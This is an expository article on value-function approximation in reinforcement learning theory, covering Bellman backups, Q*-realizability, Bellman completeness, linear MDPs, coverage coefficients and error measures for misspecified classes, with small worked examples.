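# Realizable and agnostic value-function approximation in reinforcement learning

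## Markov decision processes, Bellman backups and function classes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent (a program, or a machine controlled by one) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns from experience how to collect as much total reward as possible. Many methods estimate value, the total reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. For a small problem, the estimates fit in a table. Large problems have too many situations for that, so the learner picks its estimate from a limited set of functions, such as those a neural network of a certain size can compute. This is called value-function approximation. The setting is realizable if the set contains the true value function and agnostic if it may not, in which case the learner can at best hope to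 do about as well as the best function in the set. Both terms come from supervised learning, the simpler problem of predicting labels from examples. Neither setting is very difficult there, but both are in reinforcement learning, and explaining why requires some definitions.

### States, policies and values

Theorists model the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward function r(s,a), here between 0 and 1, and a transition rule P(s′ | s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state.

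The return is the sum of discounted rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since no reward exceeds 1, no return exceeds 1/(1−γ). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls this bound the effective horizon, because it sets the time scale over which future rewards matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, and a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives navigation as an example. If the agent earns 1 on reaching a goal and 0 before that, a policy that takes d steps to reach it has value γ^d, so the best policy takes the shortest path.

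Much of the theory instead assumes episodes of a fixed length H and no discount. The value of a state then depends on how many steps remain, so each step has its own value function. The two settings are otherwise very similar, with H in place of 1/(1−γ).

Write Q^π(s,a) for the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The optimal Q-function Q*(s,a) is the largest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking a in s. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a single policy achieves this maximum from every state, and that it needs neither randomness nor memory of past states. It is the greedy policy for Q*. For any function f of state and action, the greedy policy π_f takes the action with the highest f(s,a) in each state. The main reason to learn Q* is that an agent that has it can act optimally without knowing P, by comparing the values of Q*(s,a)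 for the actions in its current state.

### The Bellman operator

Q* satisfies a consistency condition: the value of an action now equals its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The Bellman operator T turns this condition into an operation on arbitrary functions:

(Tf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max_a′ f(s′,a′) ], with s′ drawn from P(· | s,a).

Applying T once is called a Bellman backup. Q* is the unique fixed point of T, meaning that TQ* = Q*. Each policy π has its own operator T^π, which uses the value of the action that π takes at s′ instead of the maximum over actions, and the fixed point of T^π is Q^π.

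What makes T useful is that it shrinks distances. Let ‖f − g‖ stand for the worst-case distance between two functions, the largest gap |f(s,a) − g(s,a)| over all states and actions. Then

‖Tf − Tg‖ ≤ γ ‖f − g‖.

The rewards cancel in Tf − Tg, which leaves γ times the average, over next states s′, of max_a′ f(s′,a′) − max_a′ g(s′,a′). Two maxima over the same actions differ by at most the largest gap between the two functions at that state, and an average is at most the largest value being averaged, so Tf and Tg differ by at most γ times the largest gap between f and g.

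Setting g = Q* and using TQ* = Q* shows that each backup multiplies the distance from f to Q* by at most γ, so k backups multiply it by at most γ^k. Repeating the backup in this way is called value iteration, and it needs at most about 1/(1−γ) · log(‖f₀ − Q*‖/ε) backups to get from a starting guess f₀ to within ε of Q*. With γ = 0.9 and a starting guess of zero everywhere, which is off by at most 10, 44 backups are enough for an error of 0.1, regardless of the number of states. These bounds assume that every backup is exact at every state and action. Otherwise, errors from one backup carry over into later ones.

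### Why large problems need a restricted class

The number of backups may not depend on the number of states, but the computation per backup does. With |S| states, |A| actions and a fully known P, each backup takes about |S|²|A| arithmetic operations, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A learner that does not know P also needs data. For MDPs small enough for a table, the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of optimal grows as |S||A|H³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and this rate is tight, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025). With a million states, ten actions, a hundred steps per episode and a tolerance of 1 on a scale of 100, the formula gives 10¹³ episodes. Many problems have far more than a million states. A camera image or the transcript of a conversation can take more values than anyone could enumerate, and an agent may never see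 the same one twice.

The factor |S| appears because a table treats states as unrelated, so data from one state carry no information about the others. To do better, the learner has to assume some relation between states. It expresses this assumption through a hypothesis class F, a set of functions of state and action from which it picks its value estimate.

Theorists most often study linear classes. Each pair (s,a) has a vector φ(s,a) of d features, and F consists of all functions θ·φ(s,a) for a weight vector θ. The learner then has to find only d numbers, however many states there are. The features may come from an expert's judgement or from a neural network trained earlier. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair, which is 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere, so that d = |S||A|. Practitioners mostly use neural networks. F then contains every function that one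 architecture can compute as its weights vary, and the network in effect learns its own features.

Either way, changing the weights to improve the estimate at one state also changes the estimates at others. This generalization is the reason to use such a class, but it also creates difficulties. One is that the Bellman backup Tf can lie outside F even when f is in F, unless F is Bellman complete.

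### Realizable and agnostic learning in the supervised case

Suppose for now that F is a finite set of classifiers, functions that assign a label 0 or 1 to an input x. The learner has N examples (x, y), drawn independently from one distribution, and wants a classifier f with low error err(f), the probability that f(x) ≠ y on a new example from the same distribution. The setting is realizable if some classifier in F has zero error. The agnostic setting does not assume this, and the learner aims for an error close to the lowest in F.

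Everything here relies on the fact that we can measure the error of any given candidate from data, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes as perhaps under-appreciated. If we test a fixed f on N held-out examples, meaning examples that played no part in choosing it, then with probability at least 1−δ the fraction it gets wrong differs from err(f) by at most √(log(2/δ)/(2N)).

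Empirical risk minimization picks the member f̂ of F with the fewest mistakes on the N examples. Since the same examples now do the choosing, their estimates have to be accurate for all members of F simultaneously, which costs a factor of |F| inside the logarithm. Let w be the resulting margin, √(log(2|F|/δ)/(2N)). The true error of f̂ is at most w above its measured error. Its measured error is no higher than that of the best member of F, which in turn is at most w above the best member's true error. Hence, with probability at least 1−δ,

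err(f̂) ≤ min over f in F of err(f) + √( 2 log(2|F|/δ) / N ).

This bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, and it depends on the size of F only through log |F|. With 95% confidence, about 14,000 examples bring f̂ within 0.05 of the best classifier in a class of a million, and about 25,000 do so for a class of a trillion. Similar bounds hold for infinite classes, such as linear classes and neural networks, with a measure of the class's richness in place of log |F|.

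Realizability makes little difference here. It sets the minimum on the right-hand side to zero and allows a somewhat faster rate, but the algorithm is the same and the learner doesn't need to know whether F is realizable. The same goes for regression, where the labels are real numbers and F is realizable if it contains the function that maps each x to its average label. Held-out squared error includes the label noise as well as the candidate's error, but the noise is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change their ranking.

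### Why the argument does not carry over

An agent can try to learn Q* by regression, with (s,a) as the input and r + γ max_a′ f(s′,a′) as the label, since the mean of that label given (s,a) is (Tf)(s,a). But f is the agent's own current estimate, so the labels change whenever the estimate does. F therefore has to fit Tf for every f that arises during learning, rather than the one fixed target of supervised learning. The noise in the labels also changes with f, so, as Jiang and Xie point out, squared error against these labels is not a fair way to compare candidates. The inputs can change too, because the agent's policy determines which states it visits, and a new policy can lead it to states that are rare in data from an old one.

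The analogy can be made to hold by learning over policies directly, as Agarwal and colleagues describe. The agent acts uniformly at random for N episodes of H steps. To estimate the return of a policy π, we multiply the total reward of each episode whose actions agree with π at every step by |A|^H, count every other episode as zero, and average over all N. This estimate, a form of importance sampling, is correct on average for every π. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate from a finite set Π gives an agnostic guarantee, with no assumption about the MDP and no dependence on the number of states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's return falls short of the best in Π by at most H|A|^H · √(2 log(2|Π|/δ)/N). The factor |A|^H makes the method impractical for all but short horizons, since with four actions and twenty steps, only about one random episode in 10¹² agrees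 with any given π.

In general, no method can avoid a sample complexity that grows exponentially with the horizon H. In a tree where the agent chooses among |A| branches at each of H steps, a reward may sit at only one of the |A|^H leaves. The learner sees no reward until it tries that leaf, so it needs on the order of |A|^H attempts, even though a class with one policy per leaf has log size only H log |A|. A small class F therefore does not make reinforcement learning feasible without further assumptions about how F fits the MDP or about the data.

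### Access to data, and coverage

With online access, the agent acts in the environment itself. It does not choose the start state of each episode and sees only the states its own actions lead to, so it has to explore, and acting at random is often far too slow. A generative model is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a reward and a sampled next state, which removes the need to explore. Offline data are a fixed collection of tuples (s, a, r, s′), typically recorded under an earlier policy, and the learner cannot collect more.

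A learner with a generative model can simulate ordinary episodes, so anything impossible with a generative model is also impossible online. The lower bound for the tree holds even for a learner that can query any node.

For offline data the question is how well they match the policy of interest. Let ν(s,a) be the frequency of a state-action pair in the data, and let d^π(s,a) be the frequency with which policy π visits it, where a visit at step t has weight (1−γ)γ^t. The coverage coefficient C, also known as concentrability, is the largest ratio

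C = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / ν(s,a).

The concentrability coefficient C equals 1 if the data come from π itself, and it is infinite if π ever visits a state-action pair that the data distribution ν lacks. Since d^π(s,a) ≤ C·ν(s,a) for every pair, the average of any squared error under π is at most C times its average under ν, and the root-mean-square error is at most √C times as large. Regression controls the average squared error under ν, so C extends its guarantee to π. Many results assume a single C that holds for all policies, and Agarwal and colleagues include policies that change from step to step.

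Covering states and actions is a much weaker requirement than covering whole episodes. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with an MDP that has one state and two actions. Data from uniformly random actions give C ≤ 2 for every policy, while importance sampling for a deterministic policy still incurs a factor of 2^H. This advantage disappears in the tree, where each leaf is a separate state. In any dataset, some leaf accounts for at most a fraction 1/|A|^H of the data from the last step, and the policy that goes to that leaf always reaches it, so C is at least |A|^H for that policy.

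## What it means for the optimal Q-function to lie in the class

A class F is Q*-realizable if some f in F satisfies f(s,a) = Q*(s,a) for every state and every action. The equality must be exact, even at states that no sensible policy visits. If episodes have a fixed length, the class must contain the optimal Q-function of every step. For a linear class, realizability means that Q*(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) everywhere, with one weight vector θ per step in the fixed-length setting and a single θ in the discounted setting. Realizability does not restrict the other members of F, which may all be badly wrong.

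A class can be useful without containing Q*. For example, Q*/2 ranks the actions in each state as Q* does, so its greedy policy is optimal, but the class {Q*/2} is not realizable unless Q* is zero everywhere.

Some results make the weaker assumption that a class of functions of the state alone contains the optimal state value V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a). If F contains Q*, then the class of functions max_a f(·,a), for f in F, contains V*, but a class that contains V* need not provide a way to represent Q*. Suppose that γ = 0 and that in each state one of two actions gives reward 1 and the other gives 0, with no pattern across states. V* is then 1 everywhere, so a class containing only the constant 1 is V*-realizable, while Q* depends on a separate unknown bit for every state. To choose an optimal action, an agent that knows V* still has to compare r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)] across actions, which requires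 the rewards and transitions or a simulator. With linear classes, Q* can also be realizable when V* is not. If γ = 0, the state is a number x between 0 and 1, and the two actions give rewards x and 1−x, then each action's value is linear in x but V* = max(x, 1−x) is not.

### The values of all policies

Q^π-realizability requires F to contain Q^π for every policy π. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, state it for linear classes, where the features are fixed and each policy has its own weight vector at each step. Since Q* is the Q^π of an optimal policy, Q^π-realizability implies Q*-realizability.

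A class that contains Q* need not contain the Q-function of every policy. Suppose there is one state, two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and γ = 0.5. Then Q* is (2, 1), with the better action listed first, and the policy that always takes the worse action has Q-function (1, 0). A linear class whose single feature is (2, 1) contains only multiples of that vector, so it contains Q* but not the other policy's Q-function.

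Requiring the class to contain Q^π for every policy π suits learners that repeatedly estimate the value of their current policy and switch to the greedy policy for that estimate, since they only have to fit functions of the form Q^π. But this requirement constrains the MDP severely, because a linear class with d features must contain the Q-functions of all |A|^|S| deterministic policies, however large |S| is.

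### Classes that are closed under the backup

Bellman completeness requires Tf to lie in F for every f in F. If F is finite, completeness implies Q*-realizability. Chen and Jiang (2019) give the argument in a footnote of *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. By completeness, applying T repeatedly to any f in F produces a sequence of functions that are all in F. If Q* were not in F, every function in the sequence would be at a positive distance from Q*, and each application of T would strictly reduce that distance, so no function would repeat. F would then contain infinitely many functions, which contradicts its being finite, so Q* must be in F.

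For infinite classes, the argument also requires F to contain its limits, as every linear class does. Otherwise, completeness does not guarantee that F contains Q*. In an MDP with one state, one action, reward 1 and γ = 0.5, a function is a number f, and its backup is 1 + f/2. The class of all numbers from 0 up to but excluding 2 is complete, since the backup of any number below 2 is also below 2, but it does not contain Q* = 2. This exception matters little in practice because the class contains numbers arbitrarily close to 2.

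Suppose the states are sorted into groups, and let F contain every function whose value depends only on the action and the group. This class is Q*-realizable if the states in each group have the same optimal value for each action, even if their transitions differ. Chen and Jiang prove that F is complete only if the grouping is a bisimulation, meaning that two states in the same group give the same reward for each action and have the same probability of moving to each group. Two functions in F show why. The Bellman backup of the zero function is the reward, so the reward has to be constant within groups. The backup of the function that is 1 on one group and 0 elsewhere is the reward plus γ times the probability of entering that group, so this probability has to be constant within groups too.

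Neither completeness nor Q^π-realizability implies the other. A two-state example shows that a complete class need not be Q^π-realizable. Each state always returns to itself, and the reward is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right" in both states. The class F puts both states in one group, so it contains all functions that depend only on the action. This grouping is a bisimulation, so F is complete. Now take γ = 0.5 and the policy that goes left in the first state and right in the second. Going left once and then following this policy is worth 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the policy's Q-function is not in F.

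Ke and colleagues give an example of the opposite case with three states and three features. The actions a₁ and a₂ in state s₁ share the first feature, the only action in s₂ has the second, and the only action in s₃ has the third. The example works if, for instance, a₁ leads to s₂, a₂ leads to s₃, and both of these states give a reward of 1 and end the episode. Every policy then has value 1 everywhere, which F can represent. But F also contains a function that is 0 at s₂ and 1 at s₃. Its backup is 0 for a₁ and 1 for a₂, which no member of F can match because the two actions have the same features.

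### Linear MDPs

A stronger requirement is that T map every function into F, including functions outside F. This implies all of the conditions on Q-functions above. Completeness is immediate, and Q* is in F because Q* = TQ*. To show that Q^π is in F, let g(s,a) be the value of following π from s, for every action a. Then (Tg)(s,a) is r(s,a) plus γ times the expected value of π at the next state, which is Q^π(s,a), so Q^π = Tg is in F.

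For linear classes, this requirement is equivalent to the linear MDP condition. In a linear MDP, the reward and each transition probability are linear in φ(s,a), with P(s′ | s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ(s′) for some vector ψ(s′) that depends only on the next state. The backup of any function is then linear in φ(s,a), because it is the reward plus a weighted sum of transition probabilities. Jiang and Xie state the converse, which can be proved with test functions when γ > 0. The zero function backs up to the reward, so the reward must be linear. The function that is 1 at one state s′ and 0 elsewhere backs up to r(s,a) + γP(s′ | s,a), so P(s′ | s,a) must be linear too.

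Completeness alone does not make an MDP linear. Jiang and Xie point out that a 2019 paper by Yang and Wang said it does, a mistake Zanette corrected in 2020, and they give a counterexample. In it, all rewards are zero and all states are in one group, so F consists of all functions of the action alone. The backup of such a function f is the constant γ max_a′ f(a′), which is in F, so F is complete whatever the transitions are. But the MDP is linear in the same features only if the distribution of the next state depends on the action alone. Every policy has value zero, so F is also Q^π-realizable, and completeness and Q^π-realizability together still do not make the MDP linear.

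| Condition | What F must contain | What it implies | Effect of adding functions to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*-realizability | Q* | only itself | never breaks it |
| Q^π-realizability | Q^π for every policy π | Q*-realizability | never breaks it |
| Bellman completeness | Tf for every f in F | Q*-realizability, if F is finite or linear | can break it |
| T maps every function into F (linear MDP, if F is linear) | Tf for every function f | all of the above | never breaks it |

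### Enlarging the class

The smallest example of how adding functions can break completeness is the MDP with one state, one action, reward 1 and γ = 0.5, where Q* = 2. The class {2} is complete, because the backup of 2 is 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 2. Now add 0 to get the class {0, 2}. It still contains Q*, so it is realizable. But the backup of 0 is 1, which is not in the class and is at distance 1 from both members. (The largest such distance is the inherent Bellman error of the class.)

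In the column on adding functions, a larger F can only help with three of the four conditions, because the MDP alone determines which functions F must contain. Under completeness, the required functions also depend on F itself, since F must contain the backup of each of its members. Adding 1 to the class {0, 2} does not make it complete, because 1 backs up to 1.5, which backs up to 1.75, and so on. Exact completeness therefore requires infinitely many numbers. If an error of 0.1 is tolerable, the six numbers 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 2 are enough.

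Adding a feature to a linear class can also destroy completeness. In the zero-reward example, F contains the functions of the action alone and is complete. Suppose we add a feature that is 1 at one state and 0 at all others. Its backup is γ times the probability of moving to that state. This probability can vary arbitrarily with the current state and action, so the enlarged class will usually not contain the backup.

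In supervised learning, when a model fits poorly, a richer class brings the best available fit closer to the target or at worst leaves it unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a richer class does the same for the best approximation of Q*, but the learner may then face regression targets that it fits worse than before. Ke and colleagues consider this a major drawback of assuming completeness, since practitioners use networks with billions of parameters and cannot realistically select features by hand. They therefore prefer Q^π-realizability.

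### Building a complete class from models

Jiang and Xie describe a general way to construct a complete class. Suppose the learner has a finite set 𝓜 of candidate models, each of which fully specifies the rewards and transitions, and the true MDP is one of them. Each model M has its own Bellman operator T_M. The construction proceeds in rounds, and each round adds the backup of every current member of the class under every model.

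Starting from the zero function, K rounds produce the result of every sequence of up to K backups. Backing up the result of a K-backup sequence gives a sequence of K+1 backups, whose result may fall outside the class. Dropping the first backup leaves K backups, whose result is in the class. The first backup changes the zero function by at most 1, the largest reward, and each later backup shrinks the difference between the two results by at least a factor of γ. The class is therefore complete up to an error of γ^K, so the number of rounds needed for a given error scales with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

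Each round multiplies the size of the class by at most |𝓜| + 1, so the logarithm of its size is at most K log(|𝓜| + 1). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 takes 459 rounds. Regression needs data in proportion to the logarithm of the class size, so the construction needs up to about 459 times as much data as choosing from a class the size of 𝓜. Jiang and Xie call this growth mild, which is fair compared with growth that depends on the number of states.

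Chen and Jiang avoid the factor of K by using two classes. F contains the optimal Q-function of each model in 𝓜, and a helper class G contains the backup of each of these functions under each model. The learner picks its estimate from F and uses G only to judge how well a regression could have done, so completeness only requires that Tf lie in G for every f in F. This holds because the true MDP is one of the models. G has at most |𝓜|² members, so log|G| is at most 2 log|𝓜|. In the one-state MDP, the class F = {0, 2} comes from two models, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. The backups of 0 and 2 are 0 and 1 under the first model and 1 and 2 under the second, so G = {0, 1, 2}, which includes the 1 that F lacks.

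The construction relies on the strong assumption that the true MDP is in 𝓜. Some model in 𝓜 must therefore give the right probability for every next state, including features of the state that have no bearing on reward. A model of a video game would have to predict the scenery as well as the score. The construction also ignores computation, since no one could list the members of such a class for a large 𝓜. It shows that completeness need not require much data for a learner that knows a good set of models, but a learner that has only a set of value functions cannot use it.

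### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, argues that Q* depends on what counts as the state, so whether F contains Q* can depend on that choice too. In experiments on Atari games, researchers usually shrink the screen image before passing it to the neural network. They could describe the shrinking as part of the environment, which makes the small image the state, or as the agent's first step, which makes the full image the state. The program is the same either way, but the two descriptions in general have different optimal Q-functions.

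Jiang's minimal example has one step per episode and one action. Two states A and B are equally likely, and the action gives reward 1 in A and 0 in B. The class contains only the constant function 0.5. Since Q* is 1 in A and 0 in B, the class is not realizable, and the function's mean squared error is 0.25. Now suppose the observation doesn't distinguish A from B. Then there is one state with a random reward, Q* is 0.5, and the class is realizable. The learner sees the same rewards and computes the same numbers in both versions.

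A standard guarantee nevertheless gives them different lower bounds on the learned policy's expected reward. With unlimited data and perfect coverage, the bound is the optimum minus twice the root-mean-square error of the best function in the class. This is 0.5 for the merged version, which is exactly right, but 0.5 − 2 · √0.25 = −0.5 for the version with two states, which is worthless when rewards cannot be negative.

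If the state is instead defined as the game console's full memory, including its random-number generator, then transitions are deterministic and Q* depends on memory contents that never appear on the screen. A network whose only input is the screen cannot represent that function, however large the network is. By contrast, the expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on how the state is defined, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the returns.

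Jiang replaces realizability with a condition on averages. In the one-step case, roughly, F must contain a function that squared-error regression can identify and whose average equals the average reward under every distribution generated by F's greedy policies. The constant 0.5 satisfies this condition under both descriptions of the problem. Whenever F is realizable under some description, the condition holds under all of them. For multi-step problems, Jiang proves guarantees using a similar counterpart of completeness. Jiang does not propose giving up the classical definitions, which are easier to work with mathematically, but a claim that "Q* is in F" is incomplete without a definition of the state.

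### Large neural networks, and whether anyone can check

Approximate Q*-realizability is often plausible for a large neural network. A wide enough network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, so if Q* is a reasonably regular function of the network's inputs, some setting of the weights should come close to it. There is no particular reason to expect exact equality, and training may not find good weights even when they exist.

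Completeness is less plausible. Suppose that transitions are deterministic and that p(s,a) is the next state. The backup of f is (Tf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ max_a′ f(p(s,a), a′). The obvious way for a network to compute this is to work out the next state and then evaluate f there, which takes more layers than f itself. There is therefore no general reason to expect a network of fixed size that can represent f to also be able to represent Tf. A larger network can represent the backups of the smaller one's functions, but it also represents new functions, with backups of their own. A network that can represent every function is complete, but it is no better than a table.

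Two things make this less restrictive. Random transitions average over next states, which can make Tf smoother than f. The learner also only has to fit the backups of its own successive estimates. As Jiang and Xie explain, theorists require F to fit the backups of all its functions because nobody knows in advance which estimates the random data will produce. So a network could work well without being complete, as long as its estimates stay among functions whose backups it can fit.

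Jiang proves that, in general, we cannot tell from data gathered by running policies whether F is realizable. The proof uses only a regression problem with a huge number of equally likely inputs and a class that contains only the constant 1/2. In one case, a fresh coin flip sets each label to 0 or 1, so the class is realizable. In the other, a single coin flip fixes the label for each input permanently, so the class is wrong by 1/2 at every input. The data from the two cases are indistinguishable until an input repeats. With 10¹⁵ inputs and a million examples, the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 2,000.

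A generative model removes this obstacle, since the learner can query one input many times. In the coin-flip world, 11 labels for one input all agree with probability of only about 1 in 1,000. Testing completeness still takes much more work than testing realizability, because it concerns the backup of every function in the class. Steier writes that completeness is "rarely checkable in practice" and suggests a partial check for linear classes, which is to fit value functions to data from a random policy and see whether the Bellman residuals on held-out data grow with the horizon. Growth suggests that the features are inadequate. If the residuals don't grow, that is only weak evidence that the features are adequate, since a random policy may never reach the states where the class fails.

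Supervised learners don't need such tests because they can measure held-out error. Reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset has no equivalent. Jiang and Xie describe a case in which the learner has just two functions, one of which is exactly Q*, and data that cover every state and action well. The standard methods still cannot pick the right function unless they also have a helper class that contains the backups of both. So someone who trains two networks of different sizes on the same data has no simple held-out score for deciding which one to keep.

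## How error is measured when the class does not contain the optimal Q-function

A learner usually cannot confirm that F contains Q*, so theorists also want guarantees for the case where it does not. Such a guarantee compares the learner's result with the best possible within the class, but "best" can be defined in several ways. In classification the choice is easy, because we care about the error rate and can measure it. In reinforcement learning we care about the return of the agent's policy, but the class consists of value estimates, and a more accurate estimate does not always give a better policy.

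The word "agnostic" has two meanings in this literature. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses it when Q* may lie outside F but some function in F is within a small distance of Q* at every state and action. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a learner that receives a class Π of policies and must return one nearly as good as the best in Π, with no assumption about how good the best one is. The guarantee for this second kind of learner concerns returns instead of values.

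### Yardsticks for value functions

The misspecification level is the smallest worst-case distance between Q* and a function in F:

ε_Q = min over f in F of ‖f − Q*‖.

If no member of F is closest to Q*, ε_Q is the infimum of the members' distances to Q*. F is Q*-realizable exactly when some member has distance zero.

A single state that no function in F fits well can make the worst-case error ε_Q large. The root-mean-square distance to Q* under the data distribution ν is less sensitive to such states. Suppose the best function in F is wrong by 1 at a single state-action pair, which makes up one in 10,000 of the data, and is exact everywhere else. Then ε_Q may be 1, but the root-mean-square distance is 0.01. This distance can greatly understate the error under policies that ν covers poorly. A policy that always visits that pair has coverage coefficient C = 10,000, and the root-mean-square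 error under its distribution is √C = 100 times as large, or 1.

The Bellman residual f − Tf measures how far f is from satisfying the Bellman equation. We can take its worst case ‖f − Tf‖ or average its square over the data. The worst-case residual is zero only for Q*, and its definition involves only rewards and transitions, so a learner may be able to estimate it without knowing Q*. A residual of zero on the data alone is much weaker evidence that f is Q*. If a state s₁ always leads to s₂ with reward 0, and the data contain s₁ but not s₂, then an f equal to v at s₂ and γv at s₁ has zero residual on the data, whatever v is.

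The inherent Bellman error describes the class as a whole:

ε_BE = max over f in F of ( min over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖ ).

The inherent Bellman error is the largest error that can remain when the learner fits the Bellman backup of a function in the class as closely as the class allows.

Finally, the loss of the greedy policy π_f is the largest difference over states s between the optimal value V*(s) and the value of following π_f from s. It is the only measure here based on the return the agent receives.

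### How the yardsticks bound each other

Let f₀ be the member of F closest to Q*, at distance ε_Q. Since Q* = TQ*, we can write its residual as

f₀ − Tf₀ = (f₀ − Q*) + (TQ* − Tf₀).

The best approximation f₀ differs from Q* by at most ε_Q, and Tf₀ differs from TQ* = Q* by at most γε_Q because T shrinks distances by a factor of γ. The residual f₀ − Tf₀ is therefore at most (1+γ)ε_Q in size. It reaches this bound if f₀ is too high by ε_Q at some state and too low by ε_Q at the state that always follows it.

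In the other direction, any function f, inside F or not, satisfies

‖f − Q*‖ ≤ ‖f − Tf‖ + ‖Tf − TQ*‖ ≤ ‖f − Tf‖ + γ‖f − Q*‖,

and moving the last term to the left gives ‖f − Q*‖ ≤ ‖f − Tf‖/(1−γ). Equality holds when f exceeds Q* by the same constant k everywhere, because then Tf exceeds Q* by γk and the residual is only (1−γ)k.

Together these inequalities give a guarantee close to the agnostic guarantee of supervised learning. Suppose a learner could find the member of F with the smallest worst-case residual. That residual is no larger than the residual of f₀, so the chosen function is within (1+γ)/(1−γ) · ε_Q of Q*. The approximation factor is large, 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. The argument holds for every class and doesn't need completeness, but it requires the learner to be able to compare residuals.

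The inherent Bellman error also limits ε_Q. Let f₁ be the member of F closest to Tf₀. It is within ε_BE of Tf₀, which is within γε_Q of Q*, so f₁ is within ε_BE + γε_Q of Q*. But no member of F is closer to Q* than ε_Q. Hence ε_Q ≤ ε_BE + γε_Q, or

ε_Q ≤ ε_BE / (1−γ).

The bound is tight. With one state, one action, reward 1 and γ = 0.5, the backup of 0 is 1 and Q* = 2, so the class {0} has ε_BE = 1 and ε_Q = 2.

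There is no general bound on ε_BE in terms of ε_Q. In that MDP, the class {0, 2} has ε_Q = 0 and ε_BE = 1. The difference can also be arbitrarily large. Suppose s₁ leads to s₂, s₂ ends the episode, and all rewards are zero, so that Q* is zero. If F contains the zero function and a function that is 0 at s₁ and B at s₂, then ε_Q = 0. But the backup of the nonzero function is γB at s₁ and 0 at s₂, so ε_BE = γB, which grows with B.

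When F is a linear class with unbounded weights, ε_BE is infinite if the expected next-state value of some f in F falls outside F, because scaling f up scales the misfit too. Otherwise, ε_BE is the distance from the reward function to F. The weights must be bounded for ε_BE to be a useful measure of the degree of misfit.

Suppose f is within ε of Q* everywhere and the agent acts greedily with respect to f. Since f can overrate one action by ε and underrate another by ε, the greedy action can be up to 2ε worse than the best one. The agent may lose this much at every step, so its total loss is at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1−γ). *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025; first published in 2000) gives the corresponding bound for an agent that has only an estimate of state values and looks one step ahead. That bound is 2γε/(1−γ), and some MDPs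 attain it for every ε.

### Where the yardsticks disagree

Consider one state and two actions, with γ = 0.9. Both actions lead back to the same state, a₁ with reward 0.1 and a₂ with reward 0. Taking a₁ forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and taking a₂ once and then a₁ forever is worth 0.9, so Q* = (1, 0.9). Here are three estimates of Q*.

| Estimate of (a₁, a₂) | Distance to Q* | Worst-case residual | Greedy action | Value lost |
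|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.94, 0.96) | 0.06 | 0.096 | a₂ | 1 |
| (1.5, 1.4) | 0.5 | 0.05 | a₁ | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 9 | 9 | a₁ | 0 |

Of these estimates, (0.94, 0.96) is the closest to Q* but gives the worst policy, because its error of 0.06 is enough to rank a₂ above a₁. Choosing a₂ once loses only 0.1, but the agent returns to the same state and chooses a₂ every time, so it never receives any reward. Its loss is 1, close to the general bound of 2 · 0.06/0.1 = 1.2. The estimate (10, 0) is off by as much as 9, yet its policy is optimal. Choosing the estimate with the smallest Bellman residual, f − Tf, would favor (1.5, 1.4), whose constant error of 0.5 mostly cancels in the subtraction, although it is about eight times as far from Q* as (0.94, 0.96).

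An error smaller than half the suboptimality gap, here 0.05, cannot change which action looks best. But gaps are often small compared with the values themselves. In a navigation task with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the value is 0.904 when the goal is ten steps away. A step in the wrong direction lengthens the path to twelve steps and lowers the value to 0.886, so an error of about 0.009 in each value can make the two actions look equally good.

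Baxter and Bartlett make two objections to using the worst-case bound to justify approximating value functions. Most algorithms minimize average squared error rather than worst-case error, and in many practical problems the smallest achievable ε is so large that the bound is useless. However, a class in which every function is far from Q* may still contain one whose greedy policy is optimal, as in the (10, 0) example, because the policy depends only on how the estimate ranks the actions. They conclude that searching directly for a good policy is better.

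### The double-sampling problem

A learner that wants to minimize the residual has to estimate it from samples. Fix a state-action pair and suppose the data contain one next state s′ for it. The label y = r + γ max_a′ f(s′,a′) has mean (Tf)(s,a), so it seems natural to use (f(s,a) − y)² as an estimate of the squared residual. Its average, however, is

(f(s,a) − (Tf)(s,a))² + γ² Var( max_a′ f(s′,a′) ),

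where the variance is over the random next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which derives this for a smoothed version of the maximum, calls the extra term the double-sampling bias and notes that it does not vanish with more data. Unlike the label noise in supervised regression, this term depends on f, so minimizing the sum favors functions that vary little across next states, whether or not they are accurate.

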